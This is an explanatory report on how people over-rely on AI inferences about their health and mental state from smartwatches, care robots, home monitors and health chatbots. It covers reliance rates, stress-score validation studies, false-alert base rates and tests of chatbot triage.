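# Over-reliance on AI inferences about users' health and state in assistive and care settings

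## What these systems infer, and what counts as over-reliance

Smartwatches, care robots, home monitors and health chatbots draw conclusions about the people who use them, such as that someone slept badly, is under stress, may be falling ill or has missed a dose of medicine. These conclusions are inferences, which the system works out from sensor data, records or conversation rather than measuring directly. Many inferences are right, and people benefit from acting on them. Over-reliance begins when an inference is wrong and the person it describes, or a relative or carer acting for them, accepts it anyway. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues) recounts that research on the problem long centred on autopilots and factory automation. Operators in those settings judged a machine's reading of an aircraft or a production line, whereas a person looking at their stress score is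 judging a machine's reading of themselves.

Eiko Fried, a psychologist at Leiden University, had a Garmin watch that rated him as stressed while he was working out at the gym and while he was catching up with an old friend at a wedding, according to Android Authority, a technology news site. Fried gives both readings as examples of mistakes. He had more reason than most wearers to doubt them, because he had worked with Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues on a study comparing Garmin data with the self-reports of 781 students. A wearer without that evidence who sees the same reading after a pleasant evening has to decide whether the watch is wrong or whether they were tenser than they noticed.

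### The systems and their inferences

Wearables reach the most people. Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025) puts the number of smartwatch users in 2024 at about 455 million. The watches' software turns heart rate readings and other body data into statements about sleep, tiredness and stress.

Care and companion robots work mostly through alerts and reminders. Menon's *Considering human/machine interactions* gives the example of the Care-O-bot, a mobile home robot that reminds its user to take medication, warns of an appliance left on, and offers entertainment and company. Designers of such robots leave the task to the user to keep them active. A warning about the oven therefore helps only if the user believes it enough to get up and check, and Menon points out that a user may be sure they never left the oven on.

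Home monitoring software uses sensors in beds, doors and rooms to infer a fall, a restless night or a change in routine. These inferences often go to a daughter or a paid carer somewhere else, who has even less information to check them against than the resident does. Health chatbots start with what the user types. In the multinational survey *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance*, published in December 2025, 58.2% of participants used chatbots to identify the first symptoms of a disease and 48% used them for mental health support. A chatbot that can access the user's medical records or watch data can combine these with the conversation, which makes its conclusions look more personal but not necessarily more accurate.

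These systems make inferences about physical condition, such as an irregular heartbeat or an infection; mental state, such as stress or low mood; and care behaviour, such as whether the person took a pill, did their exercises or ate lunch. For what follows, it is more useful to group the inferences by how someone could find out they were wrong.

| Inference | Subject | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
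| Missed dose | Care behaviour | Outside record: a pill count or the dispenser's log |
| Skipped exercises | Care behaviour | Outside record, if anybody kept one |
| Irregular heartbeat | Physical condition | Medical test: an electrocardiogram |
| Infection | Physical condition | Medical test: a swab or blood sample |
| Pain | Physical condition | Self-report only |
| Stress or low mood | Mental state | Self-report only |

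The two ways of sorting do not fully match. Pain is physical, yet nobody can test how much something hurts. Sleep is only partly testable, since a sleep laboratory can measure how long a person slept but only the sleeper can say whether the night was restful.

### When the only check is the person's own word

An inference about a missed dose is right or wrong depending on whether the pill is still in the box, but inferences about stress have no such clear standard. *A quantitative, multimodal wearable bioelectronic device for comprehensive stress assessment and sub-classification*, a January 2026 paper by engineers of stress sensors, states that science has no measure or quantitative definition of stress that everyone accepts.

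Part of the trouble is that "stress" can mean a bodily response or a feeling. The number on a Garmin watch is a proprietary index from 0 to 100, which the software computes from heart rate and the variation between heartbeats. According to *Assessing the psychobiological demands of high-fidelity training in pre-hospital emergency medicine*, a score above 25 indicates that the sympathetic nervous system, the branch that readies the body for effort, is dominant. A wearer who reads "stress" on the screen is more likely to think of worry or strain. The protocol of a Luxembourg study, *Geographic environments, daily activities and stress in Luxembourg (the FragMent study)*, notes that the stress people perceive may not match their body's stress response. So Fried's watch could have correctly detected his body's response at the wedding without Fried feeling worried or strained.

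Developers of stress detectors face the same difficulty when they need training examples. In the laboratory they can create an outside standard by having volunteers do mental arithmetic or speak in public and comparing this with a period of rest. Outside the laboratory they have to ask people how stressed they are. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* (Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies of stress detection in students and describes monitoring in daily life as dependent on self-reported stress. One experiment in the review *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring* took its labels from a three-point scale that students filled in after solving Sudoku puzzles. A detector built this way is accurate to the extent that it agrees with what people say about themselves, so it would be odd to treat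 its output as a correction of what they say.

Even so, self-report is a poor standard. People misremember, give answers that make them look good, or tick boxes without reading. Stress also has no clear beginning or end, as *Predicting stress levels using physiological data* points out, so a reading and a report may refer to different periods. When the two disagree, one of them is off, but the mismatch doesn't show which. A workable convention is to call such an inference wrong when it contradicts what the person reported at the time, before seeing the inference. This is a weaker sense of "wrong" than the one used for the pillbox.

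Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, propose a way around the missing standard. They argue that in subjective matters, researchers should look at whether users reached their goal and whether their well-being held up. People care about these outcomes. But a person who goes to bed early because of a false fatigue score comes to no harm, so a measure based on outcomes would miss the false belief.

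### The two rates

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, give these definitions in a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. As rates, they come out as follows:

- **Over-reliance** = wrong inferences accepted ÷ all wrong inferences
- **Under-reliance** = right inferences rejected ÷ all right inferences

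In a hypothetical example, a monitor makes 100 inferences about its user over some months, 70 of them right and 30 wrong. The user accepts 63 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 63 | 21 | 84 |
| Rejected | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Over-reliance is 21 out of 30, or 70%. Under-reliance is 7 out of 70, or 10%.

The overall acceptance rate of 84% doesn't determine the over-reliance or under-reliance rate. A more discerning user could also accept 84 inferences, made up of all 70 right ones and 14 of the 30 wrong ones. Over-reliance would then be 47% and under-reliance zero. For someone who accepted 84% of inferences at random, over-reliance would be about 84% and under-reliance about 16%. The two rates add up to 100% for anyone who accepts right and wrong inferences at the same rate. In the worked example they add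 up to 80%, so this user does tell right from wrong, though not very well.

Real results also show why two rates are needed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, adding explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, so under-reliance fell from about 30% to 25%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. With a single acceptance figure, the explanations might look like a success or a danger, depending on what the reader worries about. The two rates show that the change was in how people responded to right advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

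An over-reliance rate should also be reported with the number of errors the device made. If a device errs five times in a hundred and its owner accepts everything, over-reliance is 100%, but the owner has accepted five mistakes, compared with 21 in the example above.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a deeper objection, which is that definitions of this sort judge people by hindsight. Suppose an alert is right nine times in ten, the user's own guess is right less often, and nothing distinguishes the tenth alert from the rest. The sensible policy is to accept every alert, and the reward for being sensible is an over-reliance rate of 100%. Guo and colleagues instead define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the person's own:

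γ = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ own judgement)

A person over-relies when they follow the AI more often than a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would. The framework separates two sources of loss: following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and following it on the wrong occasions. This is a better account of what a person ought to do than the simple rates provide, but it requires an estimate of how often the person and the system are each right in each situation, which hardly anyone has for a home monitor. The simple rates are still useful as counts of what happened, though a high rate doesn't prove that the person was foolish. A person reading an inference about their own mood or last night's sleep usually has other evidence to consider.

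### Trust is an attitude, reliance an act

Overtrust is the belief that a system is more accurate or capable than it is. Aroyo and colleagues quote an account in which the overtrusting person underestimates the chance of a mistake, the loss it would cause, or both. They distinguish this from complacency, which is a lapse of attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without weighing other available evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues insist that over-reliance is a behaviour, which separates it from all three. A man who thinks his watch is infallible overtrusts it, but he cannot over-rely on it in a month when every reading happens to be right. A carer can over-rely on a monitor without trusting it much, by acting on each false alarm because an unnecessary check matters less than a missed emergency.

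Questionnaires measure how much people trust a system, and how well that predicts whether they rely on it has to be tested. The most direct evidence on health comes from Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. They gave each of 385 people in the UK a description of a patient's symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or wait. Participants then read AI-generated advice and chose again. Among the 146 whose first choice differed from the advice, scores on a new scale of trust in that particular piece of advice correlated with switching at 0.35. The correlation was 0.24 for a widely used survey of trust in automated systems and 0.07 for a measure of general propensity to trust technology. Even the new scale accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in who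 switched. Participants also filled in the scale after making their final choice, so some may have rated their trust to fit that choice. The analysis counted any switch towards the advice, right or wrong, so it measured reliance but did not identify over-reliance.

Trust and behaviour diverged further in an experiment outside health. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked people to judge whether images held more blue or more orange, with help from an aid whose accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups, while the tendency to switch to the aid's answer rose in one and fell in the other. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the difference between the groups was. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*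 (2026) said they had little trust in AI systems, citing invented facts and shallow reasoning, but relied on them heavily.

Much of the evidence on health chatbots covers only attitudes or stated intentions. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, showed hospital discharge instructions beside AI-written versions, some with altered medical details, to 338 students and then to 563 online workers. They measured how far people trusted the text and deliberately did not measure behaviour. Such a study can show that people fail to notice errors, but it can't be used to calculate an over-reliance rate.

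### Why studies ask the person first

Suppose that in 12 of the 21 cases where the user in the example accepted a wrong inference, the user had already believed the same thing before looking at the screen, so the monitor changed nothing. In the 18 cases where the monitor was wrong and the user had initially disagreed with it, the user switched to the monitor's answer nine times. That is 50%, compared with the 70% of all wrong inferences that the user accepted. Calculating the lower figure requires a record of what the user thought beforehand.

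For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants give their own answer before they saw the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible results when the two answers differ. For example, a system may alert a woman that she has missed a pill. If she did take it, she may trust her memory, or accept the false alert and take a second pill. If she forgot it, she may accept the alert and take the pill, or insist that she has already had it. Over-reliance in this narrower sense means accepting the false alert. If she and the system agree from the start, the method records no reliance. This is a sound way to measure influence, but it leaves out false confirmation, in which a system strengthens a mistaken belief by agreeing with it.

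Asking people for their own answer before showing them advice may itself change what they do. Holland and colleagues suspect that committing to an answer changes how people regard the advice that follows. People seldom have to make that commitment in daily life. A sleep tracker, for example, shows a score before its wearer has thought about how they slept.

With stress, mood and pain, there is a further reason to ask people how they feel before showing them the reading. Their own report is the only standard for checking the inference, and the reading may change it. Someone who wakes refreshed, sees a poor score on their watch and decides they are tired after all will now report tiredness. Anyone who asks only then will find that the report matches the score and will count the inference as right.

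## How an inference about the body or mind is made, and where it goes wrong

A Garmin watch infers stress from the wearer's pulse instead of measuring it directly. An optical sensor shines light into the wrist and records how the reflection changes as blood pulses past. Software then estimates the time between heartbeats, works out how much that time varies, treats the pattern as a sign of stress, converts it to a score and shows the wearer a word such as "medium". Each step can introduce an error, and each discards information that would have helped the wearer judge the result.

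| Step | Garmin stress score | What the step discards |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Light reflected from the wrist | What the wearer was doing, thinking and feeling |
| Derived feature | Heart rate and its variability | How much of the signal was noisy or missing |
| Label | "Stress" | Other causes of the same heartbeat pattern |
| Score | A number from 0 to 100 | The margin of error |
| Sentence | "Your stress was medium" | The fact that "stress" here means bodily arousal |

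### From the pulse to the screen

Movement and poor contact with the skin disturb the optical signal. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, 2025) recorded how often this happened during a week of ordinary life on Fitbit watches, which use the same kind of sensor. The signal was too noisy to calculate heart rate variability in 38.9% of minutes, and movement prevented even a heart rate reading in 9.8%.

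Heart rate variability has several formulas. A common one, called RMSSD, takes the gaps between heartbeats and measures how much each gap differs from the one before:

RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences between successive gaps)

Gaps between heartbeats of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds give an RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, of about 54 milliseconds. If the sensor misses the beat between the 850 and 790 gaps, the software records gaps of 800, 1,640 and 840, and the RMSSD rises to about 820. Variability usually falls under stress, so one missed beat could make a tense person look very relaxed.

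Software therefore removes outliers and rejects the worst stretches of data. The Fitbit algorithm discards a five-minute window if usable beats cover less than 20% of it or if it contains a gap of more than ten seconds. A window with little more than one minute of usable beats can therefore pass, and the next step receives its value in the same form as one from five clean minutes.

The label "stress" comes from an algorithm by the Finnish company Firstbeat Technologies. It uses heart rate variability to estimate the balance between the sympathetic branch of the nervous system and the parasympathetic branch, which calms the body. Exercise also changes that balance, so the algorithm withholds a score when it detects physical activity. Fried's reading at the gym suggests that it misses some exercise.

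Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*, studied 52 nurses in Taiwan who wore Garmin watches for 90 days. A nurse's daily stress score rose by about one point for every extra 1,000 steps. The researchers suggest that steps reflect workload, but walking may also have raised the score directly. Nurses on night shifts scored about 12 points lower than those on day shifts, though only seven nurses worked nights, and the researchers accept that posture and time of day may affect the score. They still suggest that support programmes might target nurses on fixed day schedules, but ask for the findings to be checked against self-reports first. If the score doesn't measure stress, such a programme would direct help away from the nurses working nights.

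Illness and immune reactions can produce the same pattern. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues) cites research on the same watch model in which heart rate and stress scores stayed high for some time after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects.

The watch produces a new score every three minutes. Garmin calls 0 to 25 rest, 26 to 50 low stress, 51 to 75 medium and 76 to 100 high, so a single point separates rest from stress. When Siepe and colleagues plotted the raw scores from their own study, they found a cluster at exactly 25, and about 57% of all scores were 25 or lower. They speculate that the algorithm holds scores there to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. Nobody outside the company can check, because Firstbeat's white paper doesn't give enough detail to reproduce the calculation.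 The watch stores a negative value when it has too little data or the wearer is exercising. Otherwise it gives a single number, without a range such as 35 to 60 to show uncertainty.

The wearer reads "medium stress", although an accurate description of the calculation would be something like "for the past three minutes, the usable part of your pulse varied in a way that often accompanies arousal, whatever the cause".

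### What students felt and what their watches scored

The 2025 study by Siepe and colleagues is the largest direct comparison of these scores with what wearers felt. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days and answered four short surveys a day on their phones. They rated the statements "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now" from 1 to 7, and each morning they rated how well they had slept. After excluding people with too much missing data, the researchers analyzed tiredness in 781 students, stress in 730 and sleep in 709.

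For stress, they averaged the watch's scores over the half hour around each survey. Their model can be simplified to:

watch score = personal baseline + β × (answer − that student's average answer) + effect of time of day + error

The coefficient β is how much a student's score rises when they feel one point more stressed than is usual for them. Comparing students with themselves matters because two students who feel equally stressed may rate their stress differently, one as a 4 and the other as a 2. The analysis of tiredness used Garmin's "body battery", a 0-to-100 estimate of remaining energy, and the analysis of sleep used hours slept.

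| | Change in the watch's measure per extra point on the survey | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | Stress score up 0.49 points | 0.026 |
| Tiredness | Body battery down 1.55 points | −0.082 |
| Sleep quality | About 20 minutes more sleep | 0.26 |

The standardised effect puts the three results on a common scale, where 0 means no association and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Sleep shows a modest but robust association. A perfect one was unlikely, because the students rated the quality of their sleep while the watch measured its duration. Tiredness shows a weak association, and stress almost none. If a student went from "not at all" to "very much" stressed, the watch's stress score would rise by about three points out of 100. Time of day made a much larger difference. With felt stress held constant, scores were nearly 23 points higher at the evening survey than in the morning.

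The average also leaves out differences between students. The stress coefficient had a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 1.29 across students. If it is normally distributed, as the model assumes, it was negative for roughly a third of them, meaning that those students' scores tended to fall when they felt more stressed.

Siepe and colleagues repeated the analysis with 15 combinations of time window and timing, and the stress coefficient stayed between 0.17 and 0.67, so the choice of half hour doesn't explain the result. But the sample was narrower than the general public. About 80% were women, the average age was 22.5, and the study excluded people with moderate or severe depression and several other mental health problems. The students also reported little stress on average, 2.4 out of 7, which left less variation to compare with the watch's readings.

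One explanation Siepe and colleagues give is that bodily arousal differs from felt stress. Excitement speeds up the heart as fear does, and earlier studies linked sensor-based stress measures to good moods as well as bad ones. A single survey question is also a crude measure of stress, and the makers of a commercial score may tune it for a pleasant experience as well as for accuracy. The researchers don't conclude that the sensor is broken. If the score tracks arousal well, the error lies in labeling that arousal "stress" and telling the wearer they are stressed.

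Leiden University summarised the findings more strongly, writing that owners rarely felt stressed when their watches reported stress. The published analysis measures how closely the watches' stress readings matched changes in how stressed owners felt, so it doesn't provide a rate of false alerts.

### A detector that does better than chance

Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues, all Google employees at the time of the research, reached a more favourable result with the Fitbit Body Response algorithm. Besides heart rate and its variability, the algorithm uses skin temperature and electrodermal activity, the change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by tiny amounts of sweat. It also filters out minutes that look like exercise, a loose strap or contact with water, since handwashing can resemble a surge of arousal.

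The researchers trained the algorithm on 45 people who took an online version of the Trier Social Stress Test, in which volunteers face a mock job interview and then surprise mental arithmetic. They labelled minutes as "stress" when the body signals looked like an arousal response, rather than labelling the whole interview as stress and the rest period as calm. The algorithm therefore learned a definition of stress that came partly from the signals themselves.

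For the everyday test, 87 Google employees wore the watch for a week and answered questions about how stressed they had felt. The algorithm flagged 47% of the minutes labelled as stressful (its sensitivity) and did not flag 91% of the others (its specificity). Of the minutes it flagged, 47% were labelled as stressful.

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of 0.85. Judging by the paper's other figures, only about 15% of the minutes were labeled as stressful, so a device that never reported stress would also have been right about 85% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this imbalance and was 0.69. Chance would have given 0.63 rather than the usual 0.5, because the scoring counted a whole stressful episode as detected if an alert came within ten minutes of it. The improvement over chance is statistically reliable but small.

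The self-reports in this test were not fully independent of the sensors. An earlier heart-rate algorithm triggered some of the questions when it detected possible stress. Participants also received daily emails that listed periods when their skin conductance had risen and asked for the cause, with "stress" among the possible answers. People who are told that their body reacted at a certain time may well remember that time as stressful.

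The Body Response and Garmin findings are compatible. The Fitbit algorithm had more sensors and looked for distinct episodes with a generous time margin, while Siepe and colleagues tested whether an ordinary Garmin score rises and falls with how stressed the wearer feels. Together, the findings suggest that wrist sensors pick up some information about felt stress, but too little to justify trusting a single reading over the wearer's own account.

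Claims of much higher accuracy usually come from the laboratory, and many of them rely on data from the same few people. Of the 134 studies that Sathyanarayana and colleagues reviewed, 84 reused existing data. About 80% of those 84, or about half of all the studies reviewed, used a dataset with 15 participants, 12 men and 3 women. A model can perform very well on those 15 people and still fail on someone older or someone taking medication that slows the heart.

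### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when the state it detects is uncommon. Suppose a watch with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity takes 1,000 readings, and the wearer is stressed in 50 of them. The watch correctly flags 40 of those 50 readings and raises false alerts on 95 of the other 950.

| | Stressed | Not stressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
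| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alerts are right, or 30%. The general formula, with p for the share of readings in which the state is present, is:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

If someone wearing the same watch is stressed in 300 of 1,000 readings, it produces 240 true alerts and 70 false ones, so 77% of its alerts are right. A maker therefore can't promise that a given share of alerts will be right without knowing who will wear the watch. With Body Response's everyday sensitivity and specificity, about 22% of alerts would be right if the wearer were stressed in 50 of 1,000 readings.

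In the first example, the absence of an alert is much more reliable than an alert, since 855 of the 865 readings without one are correct. But people notice alerts, and a device that produces a score every three minutes takes 1,000 readings in about two days. Real devices reduce interruptions by grouping readings. Body Response, for example, drops detections that last less than three minutes and joins those less than five minutes apart.

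Designers can also raise the threshold for an alert. Body Response calculates a probability of stress for each minute, and a threshold of 0.5 gave the best balance in the laboratory, with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.71. After testing what users preferred, the team chose 0.72, which raised specificity to 0.90 but lowered sensitivity to 0.42. The product therefore misses more than half of stressful minutes, partly because people dislike false alarms. A wearer who takes a day without alerts as proof of a calm day has no way of knowing this.

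### When a chatbot reads the data

The numbers a chatbot receives from a connected watch are often already inferences. The chatbot selects which to use, combines them and writes a conclusion in fluent sentences. OpenAI offered such a chatbot to the public in January 2026, at first through a waiting list (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026).

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes giving the chatbot ten years of data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. He asked for a simple score for his heart health and got an F, which rose to a D after he added his medical records. But his doctor told him that his risk of a heart attack was very low, and the cardiologist Eric Topol called the chatbot's assessment "baseless".

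Much of the bad grade came from VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise. Measuring it takes a treadmill and a mask. The watch only estimates it, and independent researchers have found its estimates 13% too low on average. ChatGPT treated the estimate as a finding about Fowler's heart. It also gave weight to heart rate variability, which Topol considers too imprecise to lead an assessment. Fowler then noticed that his resting heart rate jumped sharply whenever he bought a new watch. The devices had probably measured differently, but the chatbot interpreted the jumps as changes in his body, so an error in measurement, the first step of the inference, carried through to the conclusion.

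Fowler then repeated his question several times and received grades from F to B. In some conversations ChatGPT lost track of his age and sex, and it didn't always use his recent blood tests. Repeating a question is a useful check because F and B can't both be right, whatever the true state of his heart. The same check would work for inferences about stress or mood.

OpenAI said that it could not reproduce such wide swings, that ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Fowler also tried Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which gave him a C and later varied between C and B−. Claude also relied on the VO2 max estimate, which it graded D+. Anthropic said that some variation is inherent in chatbots. Both chatbots gave Fowler grades, although both companies stressed that their products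 don't diagnose.

These results come from one man's data and an early product, so they show which errors are possible but not how often they happen. Claude's smaller range doesn't prove that its judgement was better, since a chatbot can consistently make the same mistake.

### Testing advice against a medical standard

Advice about urgency is easier to check than a letter grade for heart health. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases in 16 versions each, for a total of 960 responses. It had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the correct answers.

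In the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses (52%). This figure received wide attention, but it comes from two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In the asthma responses, ChatGPT Health often identified the warning sign, such as rising carbon dioxide in the blood, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it never recommended care that was not urgent enough in 128 responses. It also recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of the cases that needed only home care.

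More data about a person can make an answer worse. One case described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only his symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues objected in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) that the test resembled an exam, because the prompt required a single letter and ruled out clarifying questions. A real user gets an answer in sentences and can reply. In a preliminary experiment on an asthma case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words.

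They then ran the original 60 cases through six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged (recommended too little urgency) in 17% of responses with the original prompt. With the cases rewritten in a patient's voice, the models under-triaged in 50% of responses when they answered freely and 21% when they had to choose a letter. Free answers therefore worsened the result here, although they had improved it in the preliminary experiment.

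Much of the 50% came from the marking. Every free answer that counted as a failure had told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the markers had to file under "24 to 48 hours". Most free answers also included conditions, such as going to hospital if the patient became too breathless to talk. Reducing these answers to a letter drops the conditions, just as turning a pulse into a stress score loses information. The critique weakens the case for treating 52% as a general failure rate, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it. The asthma case also remained a problem, accounting for all eight failures under the original prompt.

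Later tests of newer systems found lower rates of under-triage, though with different cases:

- *Respiratory questions.* *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, reports under-triage in 4.7% of responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% from Grok 4.1. In high-risk cases the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.
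- *Depression in older people.* *Large language models for late-life depression*, from September 2026, found under-triage in 10% of ChatGPT's responses, 16% of Gemini's and 22% of those from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Only 12 of ChatGPT's 30 responses to crisis cases contained everything the researchers required.
- *A dedicated symptom assistant.* In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, from August 2026, the assistant under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases, or 6.9%. The developers had set a limit of 5% in advance, and it missed it.

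These figures suggest that 52% is a poor guide to current chatbots in general, and that chatbots still make errors in urgent cases. The figures don't show a trend, because a harder set of cases would raise any of them.

### Consumer health assistants at the end of 2026

The product Fowler tested has changed considerably. On 23 July 2026, OpenAI opened it to adults in the United States on the web and on iPhones, including those with free accounts. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), free users got GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users got the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The company reports that its new models did better on its health benchmark and that physicians tested the product extensively with connected data. The announcement gives no results from the physicians' tests and no figure for how much an answer varies when the same user asks the same question twice.

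With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now draw on connected watch data and medical records in any conversation. OpenAI made this change because more than 70% of early testers' health-related chats had taken place outside the dedicated health area. An answer about dinner or a weekend plan can therefore include an inference about the user's health.

*ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the Android release on 19 November and that the release also covered its desktop app and its proactive assistant, Dots. On Android, the data come through Google's Health Connect, which can pass on information from Garmin and other watches. According to OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, some proprietary scores may not transfer. A Garmin owner's stress score may therefore never reach ChatGPT, which could still make its own inference about stress from the heart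 rate and sleep data it does receive. The owner would then have two inferences based on data from the same watch, with no reason to expect them to match.

In July, ChatGPT asked for permission by default before using connected health data in a response. The help page now gives the default as "Allow low-risk actions", one level above permission to read data, so many users will probably see fewer requests. ChatGPT can also now send unrequested updates, such as an alert when it detects a new trend in someone's watch data. The share of these alerts that are right depends on how many of the changes in the data are real. A jump in resting heart rate after someone buys a new watch would also look like a trend, unless the software corrects for the change of device.

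## Why people believe a machine about their own bodies and feelings

People have more direct evidence of their own stress than anyone else does, but comparing a wrong stress score with how they feel doesn't reliably reveal the error. They sense much of what happens in their bodies vaguely or not at all, and they have to interpret what they do sense. Many also assume that a sensor or an algorithm can detect something in them that they can't.

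### How well people know their own state

Some conditions produce no sensation. People with high blood pressure usually feel nothing, and nobody can observe how long they slept. Some sensations are hard to interpret because they have many possible causes. A pounding heart can come from coffee, climbing stairs, fever or fear.

People can also accept a device's name for a feeling they have not yet named themselves. *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* draws on the affect theorist Deborah Gould, who distinguishes affect, a bodily intensity that a person registers without naming it, from emotion, which is what that intensity becomes when it takes a definite form. Someone with sweaty palms before a speech might call the feeling nerves or excitement. The person may settle on whichever word a screen shows, though the device's makers may have no better grounds for choosing it.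 Dritsa and Houben (2025) note in *The Data-Expectation Gap* that companies interpret skin conductance differently, for example as stress or as excitement.

People also misremember how they felt. Hollis (2018), in *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'*, a psychology dissertation from the University of California, Santa Cruz, reviews research on how people lose track of their own states. In one experiment, people whose attention was occupied fell back on gender stereotypes when recalling how they had felt only moments before. In another study, women recalling the past month relied on a general belief that menstruation and low mood go together, although their daily logs showed no relationship. So when a watch sums up the day's stress at bedtime, its wearer compares the summary with a memory partly rebuilt from expectations.

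People who have a firm sense of their own state are less likely to over-rely on a device. Dritsa and Houben cite research on exercise in which people with heightened bodily awareness trusted their feelings over the data and used the device mainly to confirm what they already thought. In their own study of smartwatch users, people who were certain how they felt tended to trust themselves, although a reading that was worse than they expected sometimes worried them.

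Using a device might also change how well people sense their bodies. In *Body-technology interfaces*, Ricci, Martinotti and Chiappini (2026) suggest that a dancer who watches a mirror while attending to the movement can sharpen their sense of the body, whereas someone who reads a device instead of paying attention may gradually lose it. They present this as a hypothesis, supported so far mostly by theory, case reports and ethnographic observation. If it is right, long use of a stress tracker could make its owner less able to sense when the tracker is wrong.

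### When it makes sense to defer

Self-perception can be unreliable, so it is often sensible to give a device some weight. The standard statistical rule is to weight two conflicting estimates of the same quantity in inverse proportion to their error variances. An estimate's error variance is the square of its error's standard deviation (SD), which is roughly the size of a typical mistake.

weight on device = (1 ÷ device variance) ÷ (1 ÷ device variance + 1 ÷ own variance)

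best estimate = own sense + weight × (device reading − own sense)

Suppose a woman judges her stress at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and her judgements have an error standard deviation of 2. Her device shows 8, with an error standard deviation of 4. The variances are 4 and 16, so the weight on the device is (1/16) ÷ (1/16 + 1/4) = 0.2. The best estimate is 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.

Now suppose she believes that the device's SD is only 1. She gives it a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 0.8 and arrives at 7. She relies too much on the device because she overestimates its accuracy. Her reasoning is sound, so thinking harder would not help her.

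| Her belief about the device | Weight on the device | Her answer | Actual error SD of answers reached this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless, so she ignores it | 0 | 3 | 2.0 |
| SD of 4 (correct) | 0.2 | 4 | 1.8 |
| SD of 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| SD of 1 | 0.8 | 7 | 3.2 |

The last column shows that this device, used properly, improves her answers only slightly, from an SD of 2.0 to 1.8. If she thinks it is four times as precise as it is, her answers become much worse than if she had never looked at it. She breaks even when she gives the device a weight of 0.4, as she would if she believed its SD was about 2.4.

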